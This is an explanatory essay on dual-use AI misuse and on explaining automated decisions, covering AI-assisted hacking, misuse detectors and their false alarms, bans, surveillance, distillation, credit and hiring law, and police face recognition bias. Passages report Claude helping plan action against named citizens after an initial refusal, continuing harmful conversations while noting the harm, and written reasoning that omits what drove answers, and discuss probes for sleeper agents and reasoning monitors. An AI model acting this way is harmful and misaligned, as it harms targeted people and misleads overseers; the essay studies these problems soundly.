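Finding software flaws is perhaps the clearest dual-use task, because the repairer and the attacker need almost the same explanation. If Anna is repairing a login page, it is of little help to tell her only that the page is unsafe. She needs to know where the mistake is and what triggers it, and Boris needs the same information to attack the page.

Fixing a flaw can also help attackers find it. When Anna publishes her corrected code, anyone can compare it with the old version and see what was wrong. If 10,000 shops use the software and half of them install the correction within a week, the other 5,000 still have a flaw that is now easy to find. Anthropic reports that criminals race to exploit newly corrected flaws on a large scale.

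AI can speed up the search for software flaws. Anthropic's report describes a group of Chinese-speaking hackers who had Claude examine the software of security and network devices around the clock. One automated search turned up more than a dozen possible new flaws in a single month. A manufacturer could use the same kind of search to protect its customers. The same person can also both attack companies and report flaws to them. A suspected member of the extortion group ShinyHunters claimed to have earned rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that he had also broken into and extorted.

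Criminals now also use coding agents to carry out much of an attack. Anthropic's 2025 report described data extortion with such agents. In a 2026 case, another suspected member of ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, the attacker collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

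The agents' commands and their results would have made it obvious that someone was breaking into a network. But companies also hire security testers to break into their own networks, and these testers may run the same commands with permission. An accurate account of what the model did cannot establish whether that permission exists, just as it cannot establish whether a person consented to a photograph.

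### Reading a model's reasoning and activations

Developers can use a model's internal activity to look for harmful requests. One simple tool is a probe. It takes the activation v from one of the model's layers and calculates a score

s = w · v + b.

The developer chooses the weights w and the constant b by collecting requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless, then adjusting w and b until the harmful ones get higher scores. The model already computes v, so the check adds very little computation. The check can detect patterns that are hard to describe in a list of forbidden words. But Anna's and Boris's identical requests produce the same activations, so they get the same score.

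In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël (2023) raises a related problem with labelling parts of a model as dangerous. A model that knows about lies may be able to lie, but that doesn't mean it is lying. Similarly, a part of the model that responds to security flaws would be active for Anna, Boris and a student preparing for an exam. Charbel-Raphaël also argues that people would still be in danger if researchers completely solved interpretability, because many routes to catastrophe do not involve a deceptive AI.

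In a later review of his essay, Charbel-Raphaël was more optimistic about such methods. He was surprised by how well simple probes had worked on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave after a certain signal. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* replies to his original essay that understanding models better may lead to tools nobody has foreseen, and that checking for deception at each word might take little compute. Both discussions mainly concern models that deceive people, and a probe for deception would not help against Boris, because his model is answering him honestly.

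A model's written reasoning can be useful evidence too. In the dating-app case, a monitor that read Claude's reasoning might have caught some of the conversations in which Claude mentioned the harm and carried on, but it would have missed many others. The hiring tests showed that written reasoning can also leave out things that influence an answer.

Anthropic's biology filter blocked every request connected with the chikungunya application, but it largely did not hinder two other projects that used Claude to design new molecules based on venoms and toxins. The researchers' stated goals were mostly medical, such as new painkillers, but the same methods could produce poisons. Anthropic had designed the filter to stop novices from making known biological weapons, so it was working as planned. The company concludes that in such areas "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent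 harm", because it can't reliably identify what the user intends.

### When most alerts are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if misuse is rare. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is malicious, and that a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of harmless requests. In a million requests, the results are:

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
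| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alerts (0.9%) are right. A company that banned everyone the detector flagged would ban about 111 innocent people for each guilty one. For half of the alerts to be right, the detector could flag only about one in 11,000 harmless requests.

In their study of Grok, for example, Fontana and colleagues first used an AI model to find conversations in which Grok had made a non-consensual sexual image. The model flagged 2,643, of which about 1,500 remained after the researchers also applied human judgement. If the others were all mistakes, 57% of the model's alerts were right, and it wrongly flagged about 2.4% of the harmless conversations. The share of correct alerts was this high because 3% of the conversations were abusive. If only one in 10,000 had been, the same detector would have raised nearly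 1,200 false alarms, with about five real cases to find.

One solution is to follow a quick check with a more careful one. If the second check has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first's, it will keep 81 of the 90 malicious requests and only about 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones. About 45% of the remaining alerts will be right. Explanations are useful here because a reviewer can work faster when shown which part of a conversation caused the alert. The improvement may be smaller in practice, since a harmless question about poisons is likely to trigger both checks.

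Narayanan and Kapoor suggest judging whole accounts instead of single requests. Suppose every account sends 100 requests, and 20 of the requests from a malicious account are harmful. With the original detector, the malicious account will get about 19 alerts on average and a harmless account will get one. If the false alarms are independent, fewer than one harmless account in ten million will get ten or more alerts.

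False alarms are rarely independent. A computer security teacher might set off the same alarm 50 times while preparing a course. Several people may also use one account. Anthropic found an account that a reseller shared among more than a dozen unrelated customers. In another case, an attacker mixed his requests with those of honest customers whose access keys he had stolen. Judging accounts is still easier than judging single requests, but someone has to look at the evidence before punishing anyone.

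### Refusals, bans and identity checks

Developers can limit misuse in several ways without explaining the model. The examples below come from Anthropic's report, except the limits on Grok, which Conger and colleagues describe.

| Measure | Example | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|
| Access limits | X let only paying users make images with Grok's public account, and the number of images fell significantly | Users could still make sexual images privately in Grok's app and on its website |
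| Refusals | Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian hacker | In a Chinese case, Claude refused to write a report for suppressing unrest, but after further requests it helped to plan action against ten named citizens |
| Identity checks | Anthropic can make suspicious accounts prove who is using them, and bans those that fail | Attackers can use access keys stolen from legitimate customers |
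| Account bans | Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave researchers hidden access to Claude | The operator regained access within days |

Refusals are the fastest of these measures because they can stop harm before it happens. But they rely almost entirely on what the user has typed. People can split harmful work into parts that each look harmless, or take a refused request to another company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work, so a ban by one company may only delay them.

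Identity checks add new information. If X is the request and Z is what a company knows about the user's job and employer, X and Z together can reveal more about the user's purpose than X alone. The data-processing inequality does not rule this out, because Z comes from outside the request. Anthropic now believes it can safely offer its most advanced help with biology only through programmes for trusted users.

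But knowing who someone is doesn't establish their purpose either. The researchers behind the chikungunya application appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. A strict programme would also exclude some honest people, such as a capable researcher without a well-known employer.

A company can base a ban on evidence from other companies, as in the Cambodian case. Bans may also discourage people with something to lose, such as an employee who uses an account in her own name, but they do little against a criminal who can open another account.

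Prosecutors can find out more about a user's purpose than any developer can, because they can examine what the user did with the answer, trace payments and question witnesses. But they usually start after the harm is done, and many of the criminals in these reports work from other countries. A new law may also have little effect on anonymous users. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Cuevas and Ribeiro, who found that new US regulation of non-consensual synthetic sexual images did not reduce activity on the three forums they investigated.

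Authorities can also act against the company that provides the tool, which is easier to find than its users. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) concerns whether X broke its duties under Britain's Online Safety Act. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But it opened the case in January and was still gathering evidence in October. In July the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI, the company that develops Grok, build permanent safeguards into it (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, 2026). She can bring this case without identifying the users who made images of her.

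### When the owner wants the harm

A system's owner can also use it to do harm, and then the people who could change the system don't want to change it. Anthropic describes a consultant in Mali who used Claude to write most of the software for Lakana 360, a surveillance platform for the country's intelligence service. Its designers intended it to monitor about 25 million SIM cards on all three of Mali's mobile networks. It can recognise people by their voices when they change SIM cards, flag those who use encryption and infer secret meetings. It also uses a language model to write a dossier on any phone number an officer enters.

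Malian law requires a court order to disclose certain surveillance records. The consultant designed the platform to get around this rule, and the component that writes the dossiers does not require a warrant.

If every dossier were accurate and perfectly explained, an officer who read that a journalist had probably met an opposition politician could check each call and location behind this conclusion. This would put the journalist in more danger, because the officer would be more confident about whom to detain. Anthropic notes that Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting journalists and opposition figures, and better explanations would make the platform more useful to the people responsible.

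Correcting errors doesn't remove this objection. Face recognition that never confused two people would still let the police identify everyone at a peaceful protest.

Some surveillance is justified, such as when a court allows the police to trace a kidnapper's phone. In such cases, an explanation can help the judge decide whether the evidence is strong enough. This works because the judge can refuse permission, but the Malian platform removed the opportunity to refuse.

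Anthropic banned the consultant, which stopped him from using Claude to develop the platform further. But the platform kept working, because it runs on local computers with a local language model and does not need Claude to operate.

### What explanations give to people who exploit them

Disclosing how a system works can also create new opportunities for abuse. If a lender publishes its scoring rule, some applicants will use it to raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay.

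Suppose the lender gives five extra points for a certificate in household budgeting, because 90 of the 100 past borrowers who had one repaid their loans, compared with 80% of other borrowers. The certificate costs €400. Two applicants are equally likely to repay, and each has 46 of the 50 points needed for a loan. Only one can afford the certificate. That applicant buys it and gets the loan, while the other is refused.

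If 300 more people buy the certificate only for the points, and 80% of them repay, the repayment rate among all 400 holders falls to 330/400, or 82.5%. The certificate is then nearly worthless as a sign of reliability. If the lender removes the points, people who took the course out of real interest lose them too.

People who change their behaviour in response to a published rule are not always gaming it. If the course taught people to manage their money and more of them repaid, both they and the lender would benefit. A lender that publishes its rule should therefore prefer factors that affect repayment and that poorer applicants can also improve. Keeping the rule secret would not fully protect the lender from gaming, since wealthy applicants can pay advisers who have seen many decisions and can guess at the rule.

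Explanations can also help a competitor copy a model. The invented lender's letter to the refused applicant contained the whole formula, so a rival could copy the model from that letter alone. A large language model is much harder to copy, but its written reasoning helps a competitor do so because it shows the steps that lead to an answer. Developers often train a weaker model on the output of a stronger one. This method is called distillation, and it is legitimate if the stronger model's owner agrees.

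Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies of doing this without permission. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, and says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train its Qwen models. Anthropic made these attributions itself, and it has an interest in the dispute because it competes with these companies.

Claude now summarises its reasoning instead of showing all of it, to make distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs) harder. This also leaves honest users with less to check. But successful copying can contribute to misuse, because Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the copy. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can help a model acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects.

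## Legal duties to give reasons and legal limits on results

A lender that fears people will game or copy its formula prefers to keep it secret, so applicants often learn why they were refused only because the law requires the lender to tell them. Some laws go further and require organisations to publish how different groups fare, or forbid unequal results that nobody can justify.

In Northam, the invented town where a lender's income line admitted 70% of group A and 40% of group B, these laws would have very different effects:

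- Under a duty to give reasons, the lender would send 900 accurate letters and change nothing.
- Under a duty to publish results by group, it would also have to reveal that it approves group B at 0.57 times the rate of group A.
- Under a duty to avoid unjustified unequal results, it would have to show that it needs the income line, and might have to switch to the rule that also counts rent payments.

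### Knowledge without power

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) describes ten limits of transparency as a way to govern algorithms. One is that people may see a wrong clearly and still have no power over those responsible. Exposing a wrong works through shame or the threat of punishment, so it achieves little against managers who feel no shame and face no penalty. If the wrong continues in full view, the public may only become more cynical.

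Ananny and Crawford also object that transparency leaves individuals to find the information, understand it and decide what to do. Kemper and Kolkman (2018), in *Transparent to whom*, similarly conclude that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience. Amsterdam's welfare model had such an audience in an investigative newsroom and a council of benefit recipients, and a city official could end the project. A customer who can't get a phone contract rarely has the help of such groups or of an official with that power.

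Disclosure has a mixed record outside AI too. Fung and Kosack, in *Does Transparency Improve Governance?*, reviewed programmes around the world that published information to make governments more accountable. Some worked and some didn't, and they attribute the difference to the circumstances in which people received the information. A parent who learns that the local school is bad can use the information only if there is another school nearby or the head teacher wants to improve.

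Sometimes the organisation that receives the complaint can't remove the cause. *From Explaining to Diagnosing*, by Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh, distinguishes data that misrepresent people because of structural inequality from data that accurately record an unequal society. A developer can correct the misrepresentation, but changing unequal wages takes political action. The paper acknowledges that the line is not always clear. In the Northam example, the lender's income data are accurate and it doesn't set anyone's wages, yet it could still close most of the gap by looking at rent.

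### Reasons for refused applicants

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, Regulation B, a lender must notify a refused applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. However complicated its model is, the lender must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

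The official commentary on the regulation advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. This advice is sensible for a points formula with two factors, but four reasons leave out a lot when a model uses hundreds. Suppose a model takes 100 points off an applicant's score, spread over 50 factors, and the four largest deductions are five points each. A letter that names those four is accurate but accounts for only 20 of the 100 points, and it contains nothing about how the lender treats anyone else.

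Evidence that these notices help borrowers is mostly indirect. In a 2013 study, the US Federal Trade Commission found that 5% of consumers had errors in a credit report serious enough that they might pay more for a loan or insurance. A notice that gives the credit report as the reason for a decision is a useful prompt for these people to check it, but the study did not test whether the notices lead people to find errors. A borrower whose report is correct can at best learn what to change before she applies again.

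The EU Court of Justice set a higher standard for explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated check found them not creditworthy enough. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people who face such decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court ruled that the company has to explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough.

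The Court suggested that a company might meet the standard by giving a counterfactual explanation, which tells people how much different personal data would have changed the result. It also said that a company that wants to protect trade secrets must show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. This is an important improvement because companies can no longer refuse to explain a result just by calling a formula secret.

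The customer still depends on the company's honesty. In an example from Hinns and colleagues, a lender doesn't tell a woman that she would have got her loan if she had been a man. The lender would probably fall short of the Court's standard, since it hid a factor it applied. But the woman has no reason to suspect this unless someone compares her case with others.

The GDPR's rule also covers only decisions that a machine makes or largely determines, so an organisation that leaves real authority with its staff may escape it, as Austria's employment agency did. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act fills part of this gap. It applies when an organisation relies on a high-risk system to make a decision, for instance in hiring or credit scoring. If the decision significantly affects someone in a way she thinks harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask what part the system played and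 what the main elements of the decision were.

Under the Act as passed in 2024, this right was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for such high-risk systems until as late as December 2027. The proposal would postpone the rules that define a high-risk system but not Article 86, so it was unclear how the right would work in the meantime.

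The Act's other duties may do more to end a harm. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) analyses them for a system that predicts how long patients will stay in intensive care. The organisation that uses a high-risk system must give trained people the authority to oversee it, and if it identifies a risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. The provider must manage risks, check its data and correct a system that breaks the rules. Hummel and colleagues think explanation methods can contribute to oversight and transparency but can't fulfil all of these obligations alone.

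### Published results in New York

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. Under the law, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test the tool every year. The employer must then post a summary with the selection rates for each sex and racial group and the ratio of each rate to the highest one. It must also tell candidates at least ten business days in advance that it will use the tool.

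An employer can comply with this law and still discriminate. If a tool's audit gives a ratio of 0.57, the employer has to publish that number, but the law doesn't require them to stop using the tool. Publication is meant to let candidates, journalists and lawyers put pressure on the employer, perhaps by suing under other laws.

Few employers have published audits or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies. An employer with a bad audit result therefore has a motive to decide that its tool isn't covered.

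The city did little to check whether companies complied. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reported that the responsible department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department mostly waited for complaints and received two in two years, but candidates can't complain about a missing audit if they don't know that software screened them.

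Even complete publication would leave some discrimination hidden, because the city's rules sometimes let an employer rely on data pooled from several employers. Pooled rates hid the failing positions in the pymetrics records. The law is still useful to researchers and to honest employers who want to compare suppliers. But its penalties, $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, are small unless the city counts each day and each candidate as a separate violation.

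### The American retreat from disparate impact

US law has limited discriminatory results for much longer. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a power company required a high school diploma and test scores for jobs that people without them did well. The requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones. The Supreme Court ruled that the company had to show the requirements were related to the job, even if it had meant no harm. Congress wrote this rule into employment law in 1991, and in 2015 the Court confirmed that a similar rule applies to housing.

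The federal government has since withdrawn much of its support. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop prioritising disparate impact cases, arguing that such liability pushes employers to balance their workforces by race instead of choosing on merit. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints about discrimination at work, decided to close its remaining disparate impact complaints by the end of September. In December the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

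In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B, arguing that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't authorise disparate impact claims. The proposal would not change the duty to explain refusals. The lender in Northam would still owe every refused applicant an accurate letter, but the regulation would no longer require it to justify the income line.

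The order's concern about racial balancing has some basis, because an employer who fears lawsuits over any racial gap in results may quietly adjust its decisions by race, which would directly discriminate against others. But disparate impact law does not require equal results, since the employer can still justify its practice. For example, an employer could normally justify testing mechanics on their ability to repair engines.

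A president cannot repeal an act of Congress, so workers can still sue. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40, says that more than 100 employers using Workday's software turned him down. In July 2024 a federal judge allowed his disparate impact claims against Workday itself to go ahead. In May 2025 she let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim. The evidence of a pattern comes from the long series of rejections, since no single one would have revealed it.

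In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million after the state's attorney general accused it of using a model that considered the average loan default rate at each applicant's college, which she said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. She also accused it of giving some refused applicants inaccurate reasons. Giving accurate reasons would have resolved only the second accusation.

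Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024, requiring developers and users of AI in important decisions to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including disparate impact. The law also entitled people who got an adverse decision to the main reasons, a chance to correct their data and, where possible, an appeal to a human. The governor signed it but urged the legislature to revise it before it took effect. In August 2025, after technology companies lobbied against the law, the legislature postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026.

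### Britain's police raise a threshold and lower it again

British police knew how to reduce a bias in their face-matching searches and had the power to do so, but they did it for only about a month. In these searches, police compare a picture of an unknown suspect, for instance from a security camera, with about 19 million custody photographs. The software gives each comparison a similarity score and returns the faces that score above a threshold, which trained staff then review.

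A low threshold finds more culprits but also returns more innocent people. If strangers' faces get higher scores in some groups than in others, it returns more innocent people from those groups. A high threshold prevents most wrong matches for everyone but also misses some correct ones, especially when the picture is poor.

The National Physical Laboratory, a public research institute, measured the effect. It used the false positive identification rate, which is the share of searches that return a possible match although the person is not in the database. The AI Incident Database reproduces a news report with the rates at one of the lower settings. For 10,000 such searches in each group, they imply the following numbers:

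| Person in the picture | Searches that return a wrong match |
|---|---|
| White | 4 |
| Asian | 400 |
| Black | 550 |
| Black man | 40 |
| Black woman | 990 |

Obtaining these numbers did not require understanding how the software compares faces. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. Their national council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

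The forces' objection has some weight. If a woman has been attacked and a blurred picture is the only evidence, a list with several innocent people and the attacker may be more useful than an empty one. But the fall from 56% to 14% doesn't measure how many correct leads the police lost. At 25,000 searches a month, it means 10,500 fewer searches with a possible match. If one in 20 of those would have identified the right person, the police lost 525 correct leads a month, and if one in 200 would have, about 50. The rest would have returned only wrong faces, which also take up officers' time.

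The people who might have objected to the bias did not know about it. Parallel Parliament's *Police*, a page of parliamentary answers on biometrics, shows that Home Office ministers first heard of it in October 2024 and had the final report by April 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of the bias more than a year after the police did. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), given her office's regular contact with the Home Office and police.

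The government published the results on 4 December 2025. Its *Summary* (2025) of the tests emphasises that, at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. It says the bias arises "in a limited set of circumstances". It adds that public bodies have a legal duty to pay due regard to equality, and that the police responded by updating their equality assessments and reissuing their guidance. A duty to consider equality is easier to meet than a duty to achieve it. The Home Office and the police council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use.

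In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had broken that duty by failing to check whether their live face recognition software was biased by race or sex. The judges did not find that the software was biased. The ruling gave police forces a reason to commission tests, but it didn't set how large a difference in error rates between groups they could accept.

The police's main defence was that people check every match. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knows how many innocent people they questioned. A year later the police inspectorate found that the checks were not always adequate. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the findings from the Guardian's coverage. Some investigators didn't know that a match was only a lead, and in a small number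 of cases officers relied on matches too heavily. The software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

*Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, cites the inspectorate's count of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026. Of these, 74% returned at least one possible match, compared with 56% before the police raised the threshold, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same searches.

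Essex Police paused its live face recognition after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy notes that a 2023 test of the Metropolitan Police's live system found no significant differences between groups at a threshold of 0.6 or above. The force had used a lower threshold, 0.55, in ten trials between 2016 and 2019.

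The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, sets out the government's plans for a law and a body independent of the police, with powers to monitor forces and enforce standards. If that body can set a maximum error gap, forces will no longer be free to drop a correction because it produces fewer leads. Fairer software would not answer the separate objection that police can use face recognition for harmful surveillance.

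### Facebook's job advertisements

Women who never saw a job advertisement for mechanics on Facebook could not have asked the company for reasons, because they didn't know its software had filtered them out. The campaign group Global Witness found the pattern by buying job advertisements and checking who received them. It asked Facebook only to show the advertisements to adults in a particular country, so the platform's software determined which of those adults saw them.

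Kumararajah reports in *Facebook’s job ads ruling opens a new era of accountability* that, in France, men made up nine in ten viewers of an advertisement for mechanics and seven in ten viewers of one for pilots. Women made up nine in ten viewers of an advertisement for preschool teachers and eight in ten viewers of one for psychologists. He attributes these differences to software that learned from users' past behaviour.

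In October 2025 France's equality watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, ruled that the system indirectly discriminated by sex. NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm* reports that the watchdog recommended measures to make job advertising non-discriminatory and gave Facebook's owner, Meta, three months to respond. Meta disagreed with the decision. The complaint concerned who saw the advertisements, so the watchdog did not need a full account of how the algorithm chose each viewer.

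Kumararajah describes the decision as the first to treat bias in code as a breach of equality law, but the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had ruled against Meta on the same practice in February. Dotto (2025) reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that the institute said Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm. The institute also found that Meta had failed to show that the algorithm did not discriminate. Under European equality law, once complainants present facts that suggest discrimination, the company has to disprove it, so a company may lose because it won't explain its system.

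A difference in average interest between men and women doesn't justify withholding a job advertisement from a woman who would have applied. Meta could reply that more men than women click on advertisements for mechanics, so the software is giving users what they want, and this may well be true on average. But if women rarely see such advertisements, the software collects little data on which of them are interested.

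Neither watchdog could force Meta to change, but a binding settlement in the United States did require changes to how it delivers housing advertisements. The Justice Department sued Meta in 2022, and Meta agreed, under court supervision, to build a system that compares the people who see a housing advertisement with everyone the advertiser wanted to reach, then steers delivery to bring the two groups closer. The target for the end of 2023 was a difference of no more than ten percentage points by sex for 91.7% of these advertisements, and by estimated race for 81%. An independent reviewer checked the figures. The settlement set a standard for Meta's results that did not depend on users reading an explanation.

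### Algorithms as evidence

Some scholars expect algorithms to make discrimination easier to prove. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, compare algorithms with human managers, who may lie about why they rejected a woman or may not know why. An investigator can rerun an algorithm's decision with a man's name on the application, which is impossible with a manager's decision.

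Kleinberg and colleagues accept that nobody can tell what a complex algorithm will do by reading its code, but their argument does not depend on a readable model. They distinguish the screener, which scores applicants, from the trainer, the procedure that builds the screener from past data. People choose the trainer's objective, its data and the factors it may use, and human bias usually enters through these choices. If the law makes companies keep records of them, an investigator can change one choice at a time and see how the gap between groups changes.

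Suppose a company's screener recommends 50% of the men who apply for sales jobs and 30% of the women.

1. The investigator finds that the trainer's objective was total sales per year, which favours people who worked longer hours. She retrains it to predict sales per hour, and the gap falls from 20 percentage points to 12.
2. She adds customer ratings, which the company had but did not use. The gap falls to nine points.
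3. The remaining nine points may reflect real differences between the applicants, or a bias in the records that she has not found.

The company now has to defend two specific choices. The exact share attributed to each can depend on the order in which she makes the changes, but she has learned far more than she could have by questioning a sales manager.

Kleinberg and colleagues also think algorithms can reduce discrimination. If teachers write weaker references for equally good Black students, a model given students' race can learn to correct for it, although US law may not allow this. In their research on New York bail decisions, they estimated that an algorithm could let judges jail 42% fewer people without increasing crime. Black and Hispanic people, who made up nine in ten of the city's jail inmates, would have gained the most.

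Kleinberg and colleagues emphasise that these benefits depend on access. They warn that discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now if companies don't have to store their data and models and open them to testing. Upstart voluntarily let a monitor test its lending model, and could reject the alternatives the monitor found. Better proof also helps a plaintiff less if the law no longer forbids what she can prove.

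Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, are much more sceptical about post-hoc explanations in court. Judges who assign blame usually want to know a person's actual reasons, but a post-hoc explanation offers reasons that fit the decision and may not have produced it.

More than one such explanation can also fit the same model equally well. Suppose income and postcode are closely related among a lender's applicants. A simple model that uses only income might reproduce 95% of the complex model's decisions, and so might one that uses only postcode. In court, the lender could use the first to argue that its decisions are based on income, and a refused applicant could use the second to argue that they are based on race, but neither would have shown how the lender's model works.

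Babic and Cohen therefore prefer interpretable models where these are accurate enough. They warn that this may mean accepting a less accurate model in medicine and some other fields, and they want lawmakers to face that choice openly instead of relying on what they call "fool's gold". Their objection is convincing for cases about motive, but it matters less in a disparate impact case because the plaintiff doesn't have to prove why the lender acted.

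The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Kleinberg and colleagues want courts to examine the data, the objective and experimental results, none of which is a post-hoc explanation. For example, a paired test can show that sex mattered, whatever reasons the company's software prints.

### Audits that changed face analysis

Companies sometimes fix a product without a legal order after outsiders publish its errors. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for guessing a person's sex from a photograph, using 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women, and IBM's was wrong about 34.7% of them. No product was wrong about more than 1% of lighter-skinned men.

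Buolamwini had sent the companies the results before she published them. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on newer versions and added two companies. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
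| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies named in the first audit had all improved greatly, and two of them now did far better than Amazon and Kairos. Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, so those companies may have been improving too. But the size and speed of the changes make it likely that the publicity helped. The audit used only photographs and the products' answers, with no access to the models.

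These companies also had a strong motive to fix their products, because a product that recognises more faces correctly is easier to sell. The repair helped their customers as well as the people who had been misidentified. The British police faced a harder choice, because the only quick correction available to them made their tool less useful.

People continued to argue about what face analysis should be used for even after its accuracy improved. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition, and Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year, then extended the suspension indefinitely. In 2022, Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the feature that guesses a person's sex.

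In the related task of matching faces, error rates still differ widely between demographic groups. CaraComp cites research, covered by the Federation of American Scientists, in which the best-performing system as of March 2025 produced false matches 358 times as often for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men between 35 and 50.
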